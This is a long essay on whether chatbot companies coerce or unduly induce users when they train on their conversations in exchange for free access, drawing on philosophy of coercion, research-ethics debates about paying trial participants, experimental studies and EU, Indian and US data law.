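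According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt holds that withholding a benefit becomes a threat when the other person can't readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and faces an unfair price. The translator could probably switch to another chatbot after a few bad weeks, so she is more like the shopkeeper's customer. A recent immigrant who relied on this one product to read her doctor's letters would have a much stronger complaint.

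A threat of this kind doesn't automatically invalidate consent. Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion based on lost freedom, without appeal to prior rights. Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent. Wertheimer's test has an advantage here because the question is whether consent is valid. The translator's consent to the new terms is probably valid if the company gave her clear notice and time to move her files, but it may not be if the company broke a promise and left her a day to decide in the middle of a job.

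The pupil is claiming the education her school owes her, not a right to a chatbot. Steel and Wendler describe a charity that serves government-funded dinners to poor people, where a worker refuses to feed an eligible visitor unless he brings wine. The visitor is entitled to the meal, so the demand is coercive. The school is doing something similar if it requires the pupil to hand over her chats to do her schoolwork. It could reply that schools impose many conditions, from uniforms to textbooks. That may justify making her use a chatbot, but her homework doesn't require the chatbot company to train on what she writes.

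In her case, the school coerces her and the company gets the data. The company may never have threatened anyone or known how the school treats pupils who object. But the company would be hard to excuse if it sold the school a product on the condition that every pupil share their data.

### What a free opt-out changes

Whatever the baseline, the size of the loss matters too. Zimmerman suggests that a proposal coerces someone only if complying is better for her than refusing by at least some threshold *n*. Applied to the chatbot, the condition is:

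$$u(\text{share and keep access}) - u(\text{refuse and lose access}) \geq n$$

Here *u* is how good or bad an outcome is for her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing lowers *u* by 8 points for each of the three users. Losing access lowers it by 10 for the tenant, 40 for the translator and 60 for the pupil. The differences are then 2, 32 and 52. A threshold of 20 would rule out coercion for the tenant but leave it possible for the other two. Zimmerman doesn't claim to know where the threshold lies. He isn't sure, for example, whether someone who demands $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer has coerced the victim.

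If users lose nothing by refusing, the second term is 0 and the difference is −8 for everyone, which is below any positive threshold. An opt-out without a penalty therefore removes coercion in all three cases, whichever baseline is used. A penalty weakens this protection. If the translator kept the chatbot but lost her saved threads, refusing might leave her 25 points worse off, and the difference would be 17. That is below the threshold of 20, but the result depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

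The opt-out also has to match the person's situation. For the tenant, it improves a deal that was already acceptable. For the translator, it restores what she had before only if the company also doesn't use her old chats, which she wrote under the earlier terms. For the pupil, much depends on who controls the setting. If she has to ask a teacher to switch off sharing, and the teacher treats the request as troublemaking, opting out still counts against her.

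When an opt-out is hidden, a user may wrongly believe that she must share her data or leave, and she feels the same pressure as she would if that were true. The company hasn't threatened her, so the fault lies in what it told her or failed to tell her. But if the company profits from her mistake, an opt-out she never found does little to excuse it.

### Leftover samples and leftover chats

US research regulators have dealt with a similar condition. Many clinical trials take blood or tissue, and researchers often want to keep leftover samples for later studies. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) ruled that researchers can't make people agree to this as a condition of joining a trial that might benefit them medically. According to Steel and Wendler, OHRP called the requirement coercive because participants have a right to enter such a trial without it. The ethics committee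 for the National Institutes of Health's own research then changed its rules to let participants in these trials decline. Studies that offer no such benefit may still impose the condition.

The University of Utah's ethics committee (IRB) similarly advises that people shouldn't feel compelled to contribute data or samples to get a treatment that is available only through research.

Steel and Wendler use Wertheimer's definition of coercion and reach the opposite conclusion. They note that trials impose many conditions that don't help answer the scientific question, such as attending on weekday mornings to keep costs down. They think a condition is appropriate if it serves the ethical requirements of research, which include producing social value. Keeping leftover samples can help future patients with little burden on the donor, so participants have no right to join without agreeing to it. Requiring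 them to wash the researchers' cars would be inappropriate because it serves none of those requirements.

A chat is a bit like a leftover sample. The tenant already has her letter, and the company wants to reuse the text for something she may never hear about. By OHRP's reasoning, she would have a complaint only if access to the chatbot mattered in roughly the way access to a treatment does. That seems far-fetched for a letter about a boiler, but less so for someone who uses a chatbot to understand her medication.

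Steel and Wendler's argument doesn't help chatbot companies much either. Better models have some social value, but part of the benefit of training goes to the company, and no research ethics committee has to weigh the rest. Steel and Wendler also favour making donation optional when researchers would still get enough samples, and they cite data that between 4% and 40% of people would refuse. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would almost certainly have enough chats even if 40% refused. They might reply that the people who refused would differ from everyone else. That is a real concern, but it would justify asking a wider range of people before it justified forcing anyone.

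### Coercion that leaves consent valid

Millum and Garnett accept Wertheimer's test for when coercion invalidates consent. They also describe a second kind of coercion, "coercion as subjection", which is bad for the coerced person but doesn't invalidate her consent. A subjects B to A's will if B acts because it is her only way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad, A got her to act by helping to create that situation, and A is not motivated only by reasons that also motivate B.

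In the blood pressure trial, participants join for the money because they see no other way out of dire poverty. The researchers have made joining a way out in order to get scientific results, so in this sense they have coerced the participants without threatening anyone. Millum and Garnett don't think a $5,000 flu study that mostly attracts US college students is coercive in this sense. Students who refused would miss the money, but few would regard more debt or a dull job as unacceptable.

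Shared aims can also prevent subjection. Millum and Garnett describe dying patients who join an early trial mainly to help future sufferers. These patients have no good alternative, but they want roughly what the researchers want.

Most chatbot users are more like the students than like the people in the poor area. If they refused to share their chats, the tenant could write her own letter and the translator would have a difficult month. The immigrant with the doctor's letters may see no acceptable alternative, and if so, a company that makes her share chats for its own commercial reasons subjects her to its will. A user who shares because she wants better models for everyone is less subject to the company's will, because she partly shares its motives.

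Millum and Garnett argue that cutting a payment doesn't make an offer less coercive, because subjection depends on how bad the alternative is. They would sometimes raise the payment to compensate people for the loss of freedom. They also suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or who share the aims of the research. In their example, a study supplies lifesaving HIV drugs to patients who can't get them elsewhere and have no interest in its research. The study coerces those patients in the subjection sense, but Millum and Garnett still consider it permissible and probably praiseworthy.

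A more generous free plan might compensate a dependent chatbot user today but make it harder for her to refuse next year. A year of free access can itself make leaving harder, as people build up files and habits or let other skills lapse. In a single trial, by contrast, the participants' poverty exists before the offer and doesn't depend on it. It would be safer to keep the plan generous and let the user take her files elsewhere.

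In *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer*, an editorial carried by Bioethics Today, the ethicists Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch reply that it is "ethically unproblematic" for people to join research because they lack better options, or without sharing its goals. They agree with paying participants more, but do not share the worry behind that proposal. Their view fits ordinary work, where few employees share all their employer's aims. It is less convincing when one side can change the terms alone after the other has come to depend on the arrangement.

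### When circumstances do the pressing

Millum and Garnett's account still requires someone who coerces. *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context* (Fisher, 2013) argues that social and economic conditions can compel people to join research even if no researcher behaves badly. Fisher calls this structural coercion, and she wants ethicists to examine which groups end up in studies and why, instead of only the interactions between researchers and participants. Participants may understand a study perfectly well and join because research is their most realistic source of income or health care.

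In *The ‘empty choice’*, Kingori (2015) reports much the same from frontline staff at research sites in East and West Africa. Between 2007 and 2014 she observed them at work, ran 11 focus groups and held 42 long interviews. The staff recruited people from places where public clinics had few resources and a study offered far better care, and felt that participants had a choice in name only. Kingori also discusses "soft coercion", in which people with HIV can't realistically leave a study because they need its drugs. Her evidence comes from the staff, and participants might describe their own choices differently.

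Soft coercion resembles the translator's situation in that the pressure comes from what she would lose by leaving, not from the terms on which she joined. Few people's lives depend on a chatbot. Fisher's idea applies best to groups. If people who can't afford a paid plan with better privacy share their chats far more often than people who can, that pattern would be worth knowing about even if every consent were valid. But many paid personal plans have the same training default as free ones, so income may matter less than knowing where to find the setting.

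Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people or groups can coerce, not circumstances. Frankfurt doubted that the difference matters. The *Coercion* handout describes his example of a man at a fork in the road who will die in an avalanche if he goes left. In one version an enemy will start the avalanche, and in the other it will happen naturally. Frankfurt thought the man was equally free in both cases.

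The source of the pressure does matter, though, for deciding who has to address it. If poverty pushes the tenant to accept, withdrawing the free plan would leave her just as poor and without a chatbot. The company is responsible for its own terms and for any alternatives it has closed off. Kiener reports Zimmerman's view that an offer is coercive when the person making it also prevents the recipient from being better off, for instance by offering her badly paid work while stopping her from looking for a job elsewhere. A company would be doing something close to that if it paid schools to block rival chatbots and then made pupils share their chats, but not if it merely entered a poor market.

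### Freely given consent in law

Privacy law generally doesn't use Wertheimer's baseline. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given". Article 7 requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of whether people must consent to data use that a service doesn't need in order to get the service. Under the regulation's explanatory notes, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment", and a clear imbalance of power, as with a public authority, counts against treating consent as free.

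This is stricter than Wertheimer's test for all three users. The chatbot doesn't need to train on the tenant's letter in order to write it, so making training a condition of use counts against the company even though she is no worse off than before. The translator can cite the loss of her working routine as a detriment. If the pupil attends a state school, she can also cite the imbalance between a public authority and a child.

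In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on "consent or pay", where some large platforms had told users to accept advertising based on their behaviour or pay a fee. The Board concluded that offering only those two options will not, in most cases, produce valid consent. It urged large platforms to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising. It also treated lock-in, and exclusion from services that matter to people's social or working lives, as possible detriments.

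The opinion is about advertising on large platforms, so applying it to AI training is an inference. The nearest chatbot equivalent to the Board's free alternative would be a free plan that doesn't train on users' data, which ChatGPT users already get if they opt out.

In Europe, however, big providers often train on user data under "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require the user's consent. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's rights don't outweigh it. OpenAI's European privacy policy has listed this basis for model training since at least 2024. Meta announced in 2025 that it would rely on the same basis to train on Europeans' public posts and their exchanges with Meta AI, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the plan that May.

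In another opinion, issued in December 2024, the Board accepted that AI developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests if they pass the full test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that they can. People have a right to object to data use on this basis. This works much like an opt-out, except that a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough for sensitive information such as health data, and people tell chatbots a great deal about their health.

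For many European users, the company never asked for consent in the legal sense, so the question of whether they gave it freely doesn't arise. That may be lawful, but a company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis can't cite the same data as proof that its users agreed to shape its models.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has an even blunter standard. Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. One of the act's examples is a telemedicine app that asks for access to a user's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent doesn't extend to the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical advice. On a natural reading, "share your chats or lose access" fails this standard for all three users. A company could try to describe training as part of the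 stated purpose, but the telemedicine example makes that look difficult.

The act also has no general equivalent of legitimate interests, though it allows some uses of data without formal consent, including certain uses of data people provide voluntarily. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the main duties don't begin until May 2027, about six months after the first free one-year ChatGPT Go subscriptions began to expire.

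In a 2024 blog post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. This warning applies most directly to the translator. The staff cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind "Hooked on Phonics", which had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without telling them. The FTC made a similar allegation in a more recent case against a genetic testing company.

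The staff also observed that people who can't easily switch services may have no recourse when a company backs out of a privacy promise. They judge the company against what it told people when it collected their data. This standard protects the translator's old chats better than her future ones. A company that gave her clear notice and applied the change only to new conversations would be in a much stronger position, even if she had nowhere else to go. The post is guidance and not a binding rule, so the FTC would have to prove its case against any particular company.

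Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted model US legislation, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for three advocacy groups. Under the bill, a company couldn't deny service, charge more or provide a worse product because someone refused to let it train on their chats. It would need a clear yes from adults before training on their chats, and it couldn't train on chats that it knows, or should know, come from minors. Accepting general terms of use wouldn't count as consent, and refusing couldn't take more steps than agreeing.

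Such a law would protect both the pupil and the translator, and Google might have to rethink an opt-out that makes Gemini users lose their saved chats. But the law would also ban the bargain offered to the tenant, which Wertheimer's test allows. A small research project like WildChat, which paid for people's access to collect their conversations, might have to either serve everyone who refused to share theirs or shut down. If it shut down, people who would gladly have traded their chats for a better model would lose that chance.

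## Undue inducement and what payment does to judgement

An offer can be improper even without a threat. Visitors to WildChat's page lost nothing if they refused to share their conversations, so on Wertheimer's test the project didn't coerce them. But some may have agreed because free access to ChatGPT distracted them from the risks, or because they couldn't resist it. The Belmont Report would call that undue influence, though it doesn't explain how an attractive offer impairs judgement.

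Al and colleagues find three explanations of undue inducement in the research ethics literature. A large payment could make people misjudge a study's risks. It could tempt them to hide facts that would disqualify them. Or it could be so hard to resist that they join a study they don't want to be in. Each problem needs different evidence and a different remedy. For example, a clearer consent form might correct a misjudged risk, but it wouldn't help someone who understands the risks but still can't refuse the money.

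### Misjudged risk

Most writing on undue inducement expresses the fear that people thinking about money stop thinking about danger. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested this with real patients and real payments during recruitment for two trials. One trial compared ways to help people stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. They randomly assigned each patient to an offer of no payment, a smaller payment or a larger one, and counted how many agreed to join.

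| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 47 of 216 (21.8%) | $200: 78 of 217 (35.9%) | $500: 104 of 221 (47.1%) |
| Walking in hospital | 98 of 216 (45.4%) | $100: 102 of 212 (48.1%) | $300: 92 of 214 (43.0%) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial. Higher enrolment isn't evidence of undue inducement, since incentives are meant to get people to join. The team therefore asked each patient to rate the trial's risk on a 10-point scale. People who see more risk should be less willing to join, and if money dulls their judgement, that link should weaken as the payment rises. It didn't weaken in either trial. The team also tested for what they called unjust inducement, meaning that money influences people with lower incomes more, and found no evidence of it. Payment also didn't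 significantly change how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how well they understood the trial or how coerced they felt. *Financial Incentives to Address Representativeness in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Patel, Bayes and colleagues, later examined who the payments brought in.

Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, welcomed the data but doubted that it could settle the ethics. One of their doubts is about where Halpern and colleagues drew the line. Their statistical method can't show that an effect is zero, only that it is smaller than some margin chosen in advance. They chose an odds ratio of 2. Suppose that, without payment, 40% of people who see little risk join and 25% of people who see a lot of risk do. The odds of joining then differ by a factor of

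$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75} = 2$$

If payment removed that difference, so that 40% of both groups joined, it would count as undue inducement. But if the unpaid figure were 26% instead of 25%, the odds ratio would be about 1.9 and the same payment would not count. No experiment can show that the moral line falls between 25% and 26%.

The margin mattered less than this suggests. The data were compatible with ratios up to 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial, so a much stricter limit of 1.2 would have led to the same conclusion. In Ngo and colleagues' example, a ratio of 1.15 would mean that payment erased a drop from 40% to about 37%.

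Their doubt about definitions is more serious. Some ethicists think an inducement is undue if it makes a study look safer than it is. A patient misled in this way could still act consistently on her mistaken view, so the link between perceived risk and joining would look normal. The team's own plan for the study, *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)* (Halpern and Stephens-Shields, 2019), had defined the worry as payment "blunting peoples' perceptions of research risks". Halpern and colleagues found no significant effect of payment on perceived risk. That helps, but they didn't set a margin for this comparison, so the result doesn't rule out a difference.

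### Eating insects for $30

Patients can understand a risk and still make a choice that is bad for them. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) tried to measure how often that happens and whether larger payments make it worse. He offered 671 US students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms, silkworm pupae and mole crickets. The students knew both amounts and knew they were assigned at random, so they had no reason to take the larger sum as a sign that the insects were especially nasty.

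In the main version of the experiment, students then chose between two six-minute videos, one on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. Raising the offer from $3 to $30 increased the share who picked the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%. Students with more to gain were more likely to look for reasons to say yes, as people who worry about undue inducement would predict. The videos may also have affected whether students agreed to eat the insects. Among students who could watch one, the larger payment raised the share willing to do so from 38% to 71%. Among those who couldn't, the share rose from 36% to 59%, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

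After the students had decided, Ambuehl handed them the insects and made them look at, touch and smell each one. He then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. A student who had agreed to $30 and now wanted at least $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Some students misjudged how they would feel at both payments, but those paid $30 were more often glad of the deal.

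A legal limit on payments would make sense if the $3 offer did more good than harm and the $30 offer did more harm than good. That depends on how much weight a regulator gives to people who lose. Let *G* be the average gain and *L* the average size of the loss at some payment, and let α be the weight on losses and 1 − α the weight on gains. The offer does more good than harm if

$$(1-\alpha)\,G > \alpha L, \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

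Ambuehl's estimate of the right-hand side was 0.183 for the $3 offer and 0.915 for the $30 offer. The $3 offer was therefore acceptable only to someone who gave a dollar of loss less than a quarter of the weight of a dollar of gain, while the $30 offer remained acceptable until losses had nearly eleven times the weight of gains. Anyone strict enough to ban the larger payment would already have banned the smaller one. A regulator who cared a great deal about the losers would have a case for ending the trade, but not for allowing it and capping the price.

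The initial offer might have affected the prices that students named later, so Ambuehl repeated the calculation with prices from students who had seen no video and could earn only $3. In this version, the larger payment increased both losses and gains, but a cap was still not justified, however heavily losses were weighted.

### Why a one-sided search can be sensible

Larger payments biased what people looked at, but this didn't make a case for capping payments. According to Ambuehl, that is because a perfectly rational person would also look at different information if the payment changed. His other main experiment shows why they would.

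He gave 58 students in Germany €110 each and offered them between €20 and €80 to take a 50% risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they could consult one of two computerised advisers. The Bold Advisor always recommended the gamble when it was safe, but also half the time when it wasn't. The Cautious Advisor always warned against a losing gamble, but also against half the safe ones.

Suppose a student plays 100 rounds, 50 of them safe, and is paid each time she gambles, even if she loses the €100. If she follows the Bold Advisor, she gambles 75 times and loses €100 in 25 of them. If she follows the Cautious Advisor, she gambles 25 times and never loses. At €20 a round, the Bold Advisor costs her €1,000 overall and the Cautious Advisor earns her €500. At €80, the Bold Advisor earns her €3,500 and the Cautious Advisor €2,000. Someone who only cares about the average result should switch to the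 Bold Advisor once the payment passes €50, because she misses a larger payment each time she wrongly stays out. In the experiment, participants chose the Bold Advisor 29.7% of the time at the lower payments and 47.4% of the time at the higher ones.

The students weren't perfectly rational, though. Whatever the payment, they should on average have put the chance of a safe gamble at 50%. They came close at the lower payments but put it at 56.6% at the higher ones, so higher payments made them somewhat too optimistic. To see whether this hurt them, Ambuehl later showed them equivalent gambles with the odds written out and asked what each was worth to them. Just under 20% of the original decisions at low payments were mistakes, and slightly more at high payments. Again, the results didn't support a cap, although the evidence was weaker for rounds in which a student who lost the €100 also forfeited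 the payment. A follow-up with 348 people, some of whom got the payment immediately and faced the possible loss three months later, didn't support a cap either.

The follow-up is the part of Ambuehl's work that most resembles sharing chats, because a chatbot user gets her answer now and any harm comes later. But his participants knew that they could lose a fixed sum, and they had been told the odds. The tenant who mentions her rent arrears in a letter about a boiler can't know how much she could lose or how likely that is. A contractor might read the letter, it might leak, or nothing might happen. A person can't sensibly weigh €100 against a risk she has never thought of. Ambuehl also measured only whether people ended up better off by their own standards. He leaves autonomy and consent to future research, and doubts that an experiment in which students ate crickets settles the question for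 egg donors or surrogate mothers.

### Risks that are hard to picture

Singer and Couper (2008), in *Do Incentives Unduly Influence Survey Participation?*, studied the risk that someone would link a person's name to her survey answers, which is much closer to the risk of sharing chats. They described imaginary surveys to members of an online panel and asked how willing they would be to take part. The descriptions varied in payment ($10 or $50), topic and chance of exposure (zero, one in a million, one in ten or not mentioned). They also included possible consequences of exposure. In one, panel members were asked to imagine that they had cheated on a partner, who might leave if the answers came out.

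People were more willing to take part when the payment was higher and less willing when the risk was higher. As in the Halpern trials, the larger payment didn't make them less sensitive to the risk, and this held for sensitive topics and for people with household incomes under $25,000. The sample was large, with 4,603 people in the analysis, but far from typical. Only 2.9% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and Singer and Couper left out everyone who hadn't noticed that the descriptions differed. The studies described were also hypothetical, so no one actually received $50 or put a marriage at risk.

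An earlier experiment by the same team stated the chance of exposure without saying what harm it could do, and this didn't have the expected effect on willingness. People took the risk into account only after the researchers described the harm in this experiment. This is the most useful finding for chat data, because a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone" describes no harm. If users of a free chatbot ignore the risks of sharing, the vague wording may explain this better than the attraction of free access. If so, lowering the value of the offer wouldn't fix it.

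Large payments in medicine can even make people more cautious. *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?* (Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau, 2014) reports an experiment in which 275 people, mostly students, believed they were applying for a trial of a memory pill. Those who could earn £1,000 kept the page about side effects open for an average of 304 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for those who would get only their travel costs. In groups that also had to memorise five digits, the pattern reversed, to 49 seconds with £1,000 and 133 seconds with no payment. It is hard to see how the memory task could have caused this, because the paper says participants saw the digits only after leaving the side-effects page. If distraction did have this effect, it would matter for chatbots, since people often accept terms while trying to do something else. The payments had no measurable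 effect on how risky people thought the pill was or what they remembered about it.

Someone offered £1,000 to swallow one pill will wonder what is wrong with it, but a free chatbot is unlikely to put anyone on guard, because people are used to free email, maps and search. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* considers the worry about judgement most serious when someone hasn't already thought about the options and the one on offer is risky or unpleasant. Few people have a settled view about training data when they sign up for a chatbot, which is a reason for concern, but for most of them the risk is small, so they meet only the first condition.

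### Concealment

A drug trial can be safe for most people and dangerous for a few, such as those with a particular heart condition. Researchers exclude them, but this works only if volunteers tell the truth. Al and colleagues cite evidence that money leads some people to hide illnesses, drug use or their participation in other trials. They also cite research suggesting that larger payments don't cause more lying than smaller ones, so capping payments wouldn't obviously help.

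In *Compensation for cures*, Anomaly and Savulescu (2019) propose checking what volunteers disclose instead of paying them less. Researchers can test volunteers' blood for infections and consult registries of people already enrolled in other studies. Anomaly and Savulescu add that low payments might attract only very poor volunteers, who may be more likely to have conditions they don't disclose.

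Chatbot users have less to hide than volunteers who are screened for heart conditions. The clearest equivalent is probably lying to get OpenAI's free tokens. The housing charity's owner could save $60 a month by claiming to have permission to share its data without having asked a single tenant. This would expose other people, whereas a volunteer who lies about her heart mostly endangers herself. OpenAI could reduce the problem by asking to see an organisation's user consent notice before giving it any tokens. Teenagers who enter a false date of birth to get an adult plan are harder to deal with, because a serious age check requires identity documents or face scans, which are more sensitive than most chats.

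Payment could also make the data less truthful even if no one hides anything about themselves. *Adaptation of a mobile phone health survey for risk factors* describes interviews in Colombia about offering people the equivalent of $2 in phone credit to answer a health survey. Some interviewees expected respondents to say whatever came into their heads to get the money quickly. Most interviewees disliked the offer because criminals use promises of prizes to extort money by phone. The concern about careless answers was a prediction, and a randomised trial is more reassuring. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, a larger incentive brought in more responses but mostly made no difference to how much sensitive information people disclosed.

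Users of most free chatbot plans have little reason to fake anything, because their access doesn't depend on what they type. The tenant wants a usable letter, so she describes her boiler accurately. False feedback becomes more likely when a reward seems to depend on the answer, as with the Indian users who had heard that blaming the price might get them a discounted ChatGPT Go plan.

### Offers people can't bring themselves to refuse

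Al and colleagues accept that neither misjudged risk nor concealment is a good reason to limit incentives. They argue for a limit partly on grounds of justice, since large incentives might leave poorer people bearing most of the burdens of research, and partly on grounds of voluntariness. To show how an incentive can undermine voluntariness, they imagine someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but needs the money and reluctantly joins. She hasn't misunderstood anything or lied to anyone. They think the offer has controlled her, and that this is wrong even if the study is perfectly safe.

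Ambuehl's account of the same literature rules out such a case. He writes that an offer "genuinely too good to refuse cannot constitute undue inducement", because a person with clear judgement would accept it. The disagreement is about what inducement can damage. A distrustful volunteer who is right to take the money has no complaint if the only danger is a bad decision, but she might have one if the decision also has to be her own.

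Many people work for the money and would rather stay at home, so Al and colleagues need a way to separate ordinary reluctance from control. They borrow one from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a decision isn't authentically someone's own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. They suggest looking for signs of alienation in how many participants drop out or say they regret joining, compared with similar trials that pay less.

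This test doesn't identify what a participant resents. A woman who joins a study to pay her rent may well feel alienated when she thinks back on it, but she could resent her poverty rather than the offer, and cutting the payment would leave her poor. It might be better to ask whether she wishes nobody had made the offer, since someone who was merely short of money would usually say no.

Defenders of high payment also point out that employers routinely use money to overcome reluctance. Al and colleagues reply that trials use people's bodies, over which people have a special claim, and that medicine would lose public trust if people took part against their will. Much of that reply doesn't apply to chat data, whatever its merits in medicine, because nobody puts anything into the tenant's body. People do have strong claims over their private conversations, but they also regularly trade some privacy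 for convenience, as with supermarket loyalty cards. The standard of voluntariness for ordinary chats should probably be closer to the standard for a purchase than to the one for a drug trial. It should be higher for someone's account of her abortion or her suicidal thoughts.

### The €100 limit

As practical guidance, Al and colleagues suggest that incentives, on top of any reimbursement and compensation, shouldn't exceed €100. They call the figure provisional and don't derive it from anything. They say that, in principle, an incentive is too large if there is reason to believe it threatens voluntary consent, and they admit that what counts as large varies between groups. They would let researchers exceed the limit in studies designed to find out where it should be.

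The evidence neither supports €100 nor shows that it is wrong. Three of the four payments in the Halpern trials were well above it, at $200, $300 and $500, and patients who could get more didn't report feeling significantly more coerced. But feeling coerced differs from feeling alienated from a decision, and Halpern and colleagues weren't looking for people who had wanted to refuse. Al and colleagues argue that researchers should be cautious until there is better data, and cite evidence that as little as £5 can improve recruitment. Ambuehl notes, however, that unnecessary limits slow medical progress and leave people underpaid for what they contribute. Whether a low payment also exploits participants is a separate dispute.

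The limit works badly for free software because list price is a poor measure of how hard an offer is to refuse. A year of ChatGPT Go in India, worth about $54 at list price, would pass. Google's 18-month Gemini subscription, worth $400, didn't depend on sharing data, but would have failed if it had. A student may barely use a $400 plan, while the immigrant who relies on a chatbot to read her doctor's letters might find a free plan almost impossible to give up.

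Dropout is also a poor guide when people depend on the product. A volunteer who regrets joining a trial can leave and usually go back to her old life, but a dependent user who regrets sharing her chats may stay because she needs the chatbot. A low dropout rate could therefore mean either that users are content or that they are stuck. Counting how many switch off training would be more informative, but only where they can do so without losing anything. Users in that position can also refuse the offer, because they can keep the chatbot without sharing their chats, as Anees Hassan, the doctoral student in Hyderabad, did.

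### What ethics review rules out

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks nearly all of this worry is a mistake. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), he argues that a trial that meets the basic ethical requirements for research can't create undue inducement, because those requirements already exclude a substantial risk of serious harm. Stuart Rennie's blog post for Bioethics Today, *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, summarises a later version of the argument by Emanuel and colleagues, in which an inducement is undue only if an attractive offer undermines someone's judgement and leads her to take serious risks that threaten her fundamental interests. On this view, an offer without serious risks is unobjectionable, however attractive it is. If researchers are luring people into a dangerous study, the fault is the danger, and an ethics committee should have stopped the study.

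Largent and colleagues explain why the amount of money then doesn't matter. A committee has to decide whether taking part is reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit, and offering a thousand dollars can't make reasonable participation unreasonable. Anomaly and Savulescu draw the same conclusion and would allow payments of any size once the other safeguards are in place. They also doubt that committees can spot clouded judgement. In their thought experiment, a valuable trial carries a 10% chance of death and few people will join for $10,000. They ask how an expert would know whether another $5,000 would stop someone thinking clearly. The example fits awkwardly with Emanuel's reasoning, though, because he relies on review to exclude risks as serious as a 10% chance of death.

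Even if Emanuel is right about misjudged risk, a review of risk can't show that participants want to take part. Al and colleagues' distrustful volunteer, for example, could be in a very safe study. Emanuel can reply that being talked into something harmless is rarely a grave wrong.

No committee of this kind normally reviews a company's plan to train on users' chats, so Emanuel's argument can't justify the plan. Largent and colleagues write of "well-functioning independent review", and nearly every element of that is missing here. The balancing test that European companies carry out before relying on legitimate interests is loosely similar, but the company does the assessment itself, and a regulator looks at it only later, if at all.

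The lack of review doesn't make free chatbots an undue inducement. Supermarket loyalty cards aren't reviewed either, and asking a chatbot for a soup recipe carries no serious risk with or without a committee's approval. But without review, someone else has to show that the risk is low, and the risk varies between users. A trial committee can require researchers to exclude people for whom a study would be dangerous, whereas a general chatbot is open to everyone. A woman hiding from a violent ex-partner might type in her new address to ask about local schools. Harm to her is unlikely but could be catastrophic, and she may be using a product that trains on her chats, rather than one that doesn't, because it is free.

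A committee also approves a particular study with a stated purpose, but a company can use the same conversations to train several generations of models, for purposes it hadn't decided on when the user agreed. That makes the risk hard to assess, even for an expert.

### Dependency and principled objections

Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, agree with Emanuel that most incentives are harmless, and they don't think the size of an incentive matters in itself. Paying someone $1,000 to fill in a psychological questionnaire would be foolish, they write, but not unethical. They think an incentive becomes suspect if the participant depends on the researcher, if the risks are particularly high or if the research is degrading. It is also suspect if people dislike the study so much that only a large incentive will persuade them to take part, and more so if they object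 on principle.

Grant and Sugarman's example of dependency is a psychology professor who gives students extra credit for joining her research. She has legitimate power over grades, which are supposed to reflect learning, and uses it to get something unrelated for herself. They think it would be better to pay the students cash, and better still not to recruit them.

The pupil whose school requires a chatbot is in nearly the same position as those students, especially if her teacher offers extra marks for rating its answers. The translator is a less obvious case. The company legitimately controls a tool she relies on, and it would be using that control to get her conversations. It could say the two are related because it wants the conversations to improve the same tool, but that justifies fixing a translation bug much better than it justifies training a future model to do her job. Under Grant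 and Sugarman's remedy, the company would do better to leave her access alone and offer her money for her data, even though cash looks more like a bribe than a free plan does.

An incentive that overcomes a principled objection, unlike one that overcomes ordinary dislike, gets someone to act against what she sees as her duty. Grant and Sugarman compare this to paying religious people to work on the Sabbath. A therapist who shares notes about her clients in exchange for free tokens would be in that position, and so would a novelist who thinks training on people's writing is theft but needs a chatbot to keep up with her day job. The therapist's case is more serious because her clients also have a complaint.

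Researchers can't directly observe how strongly people object to a study, so Grant and Sugarman offer a rule of thumb. If researchers can't recruit participants without large incentives, people probably have strong objections to the study. A chatbot company that trains on users' data by default can't apply this test, because it gets data from everyone who hasn't opted out and doesn't need to raise its offer to overcome their reluctance. The number of free tokens OpenAI gives developers in exchange for their data may be a better sign of how reluctant people are, because that sharing is off by default.

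### Judging an offer against living conditions

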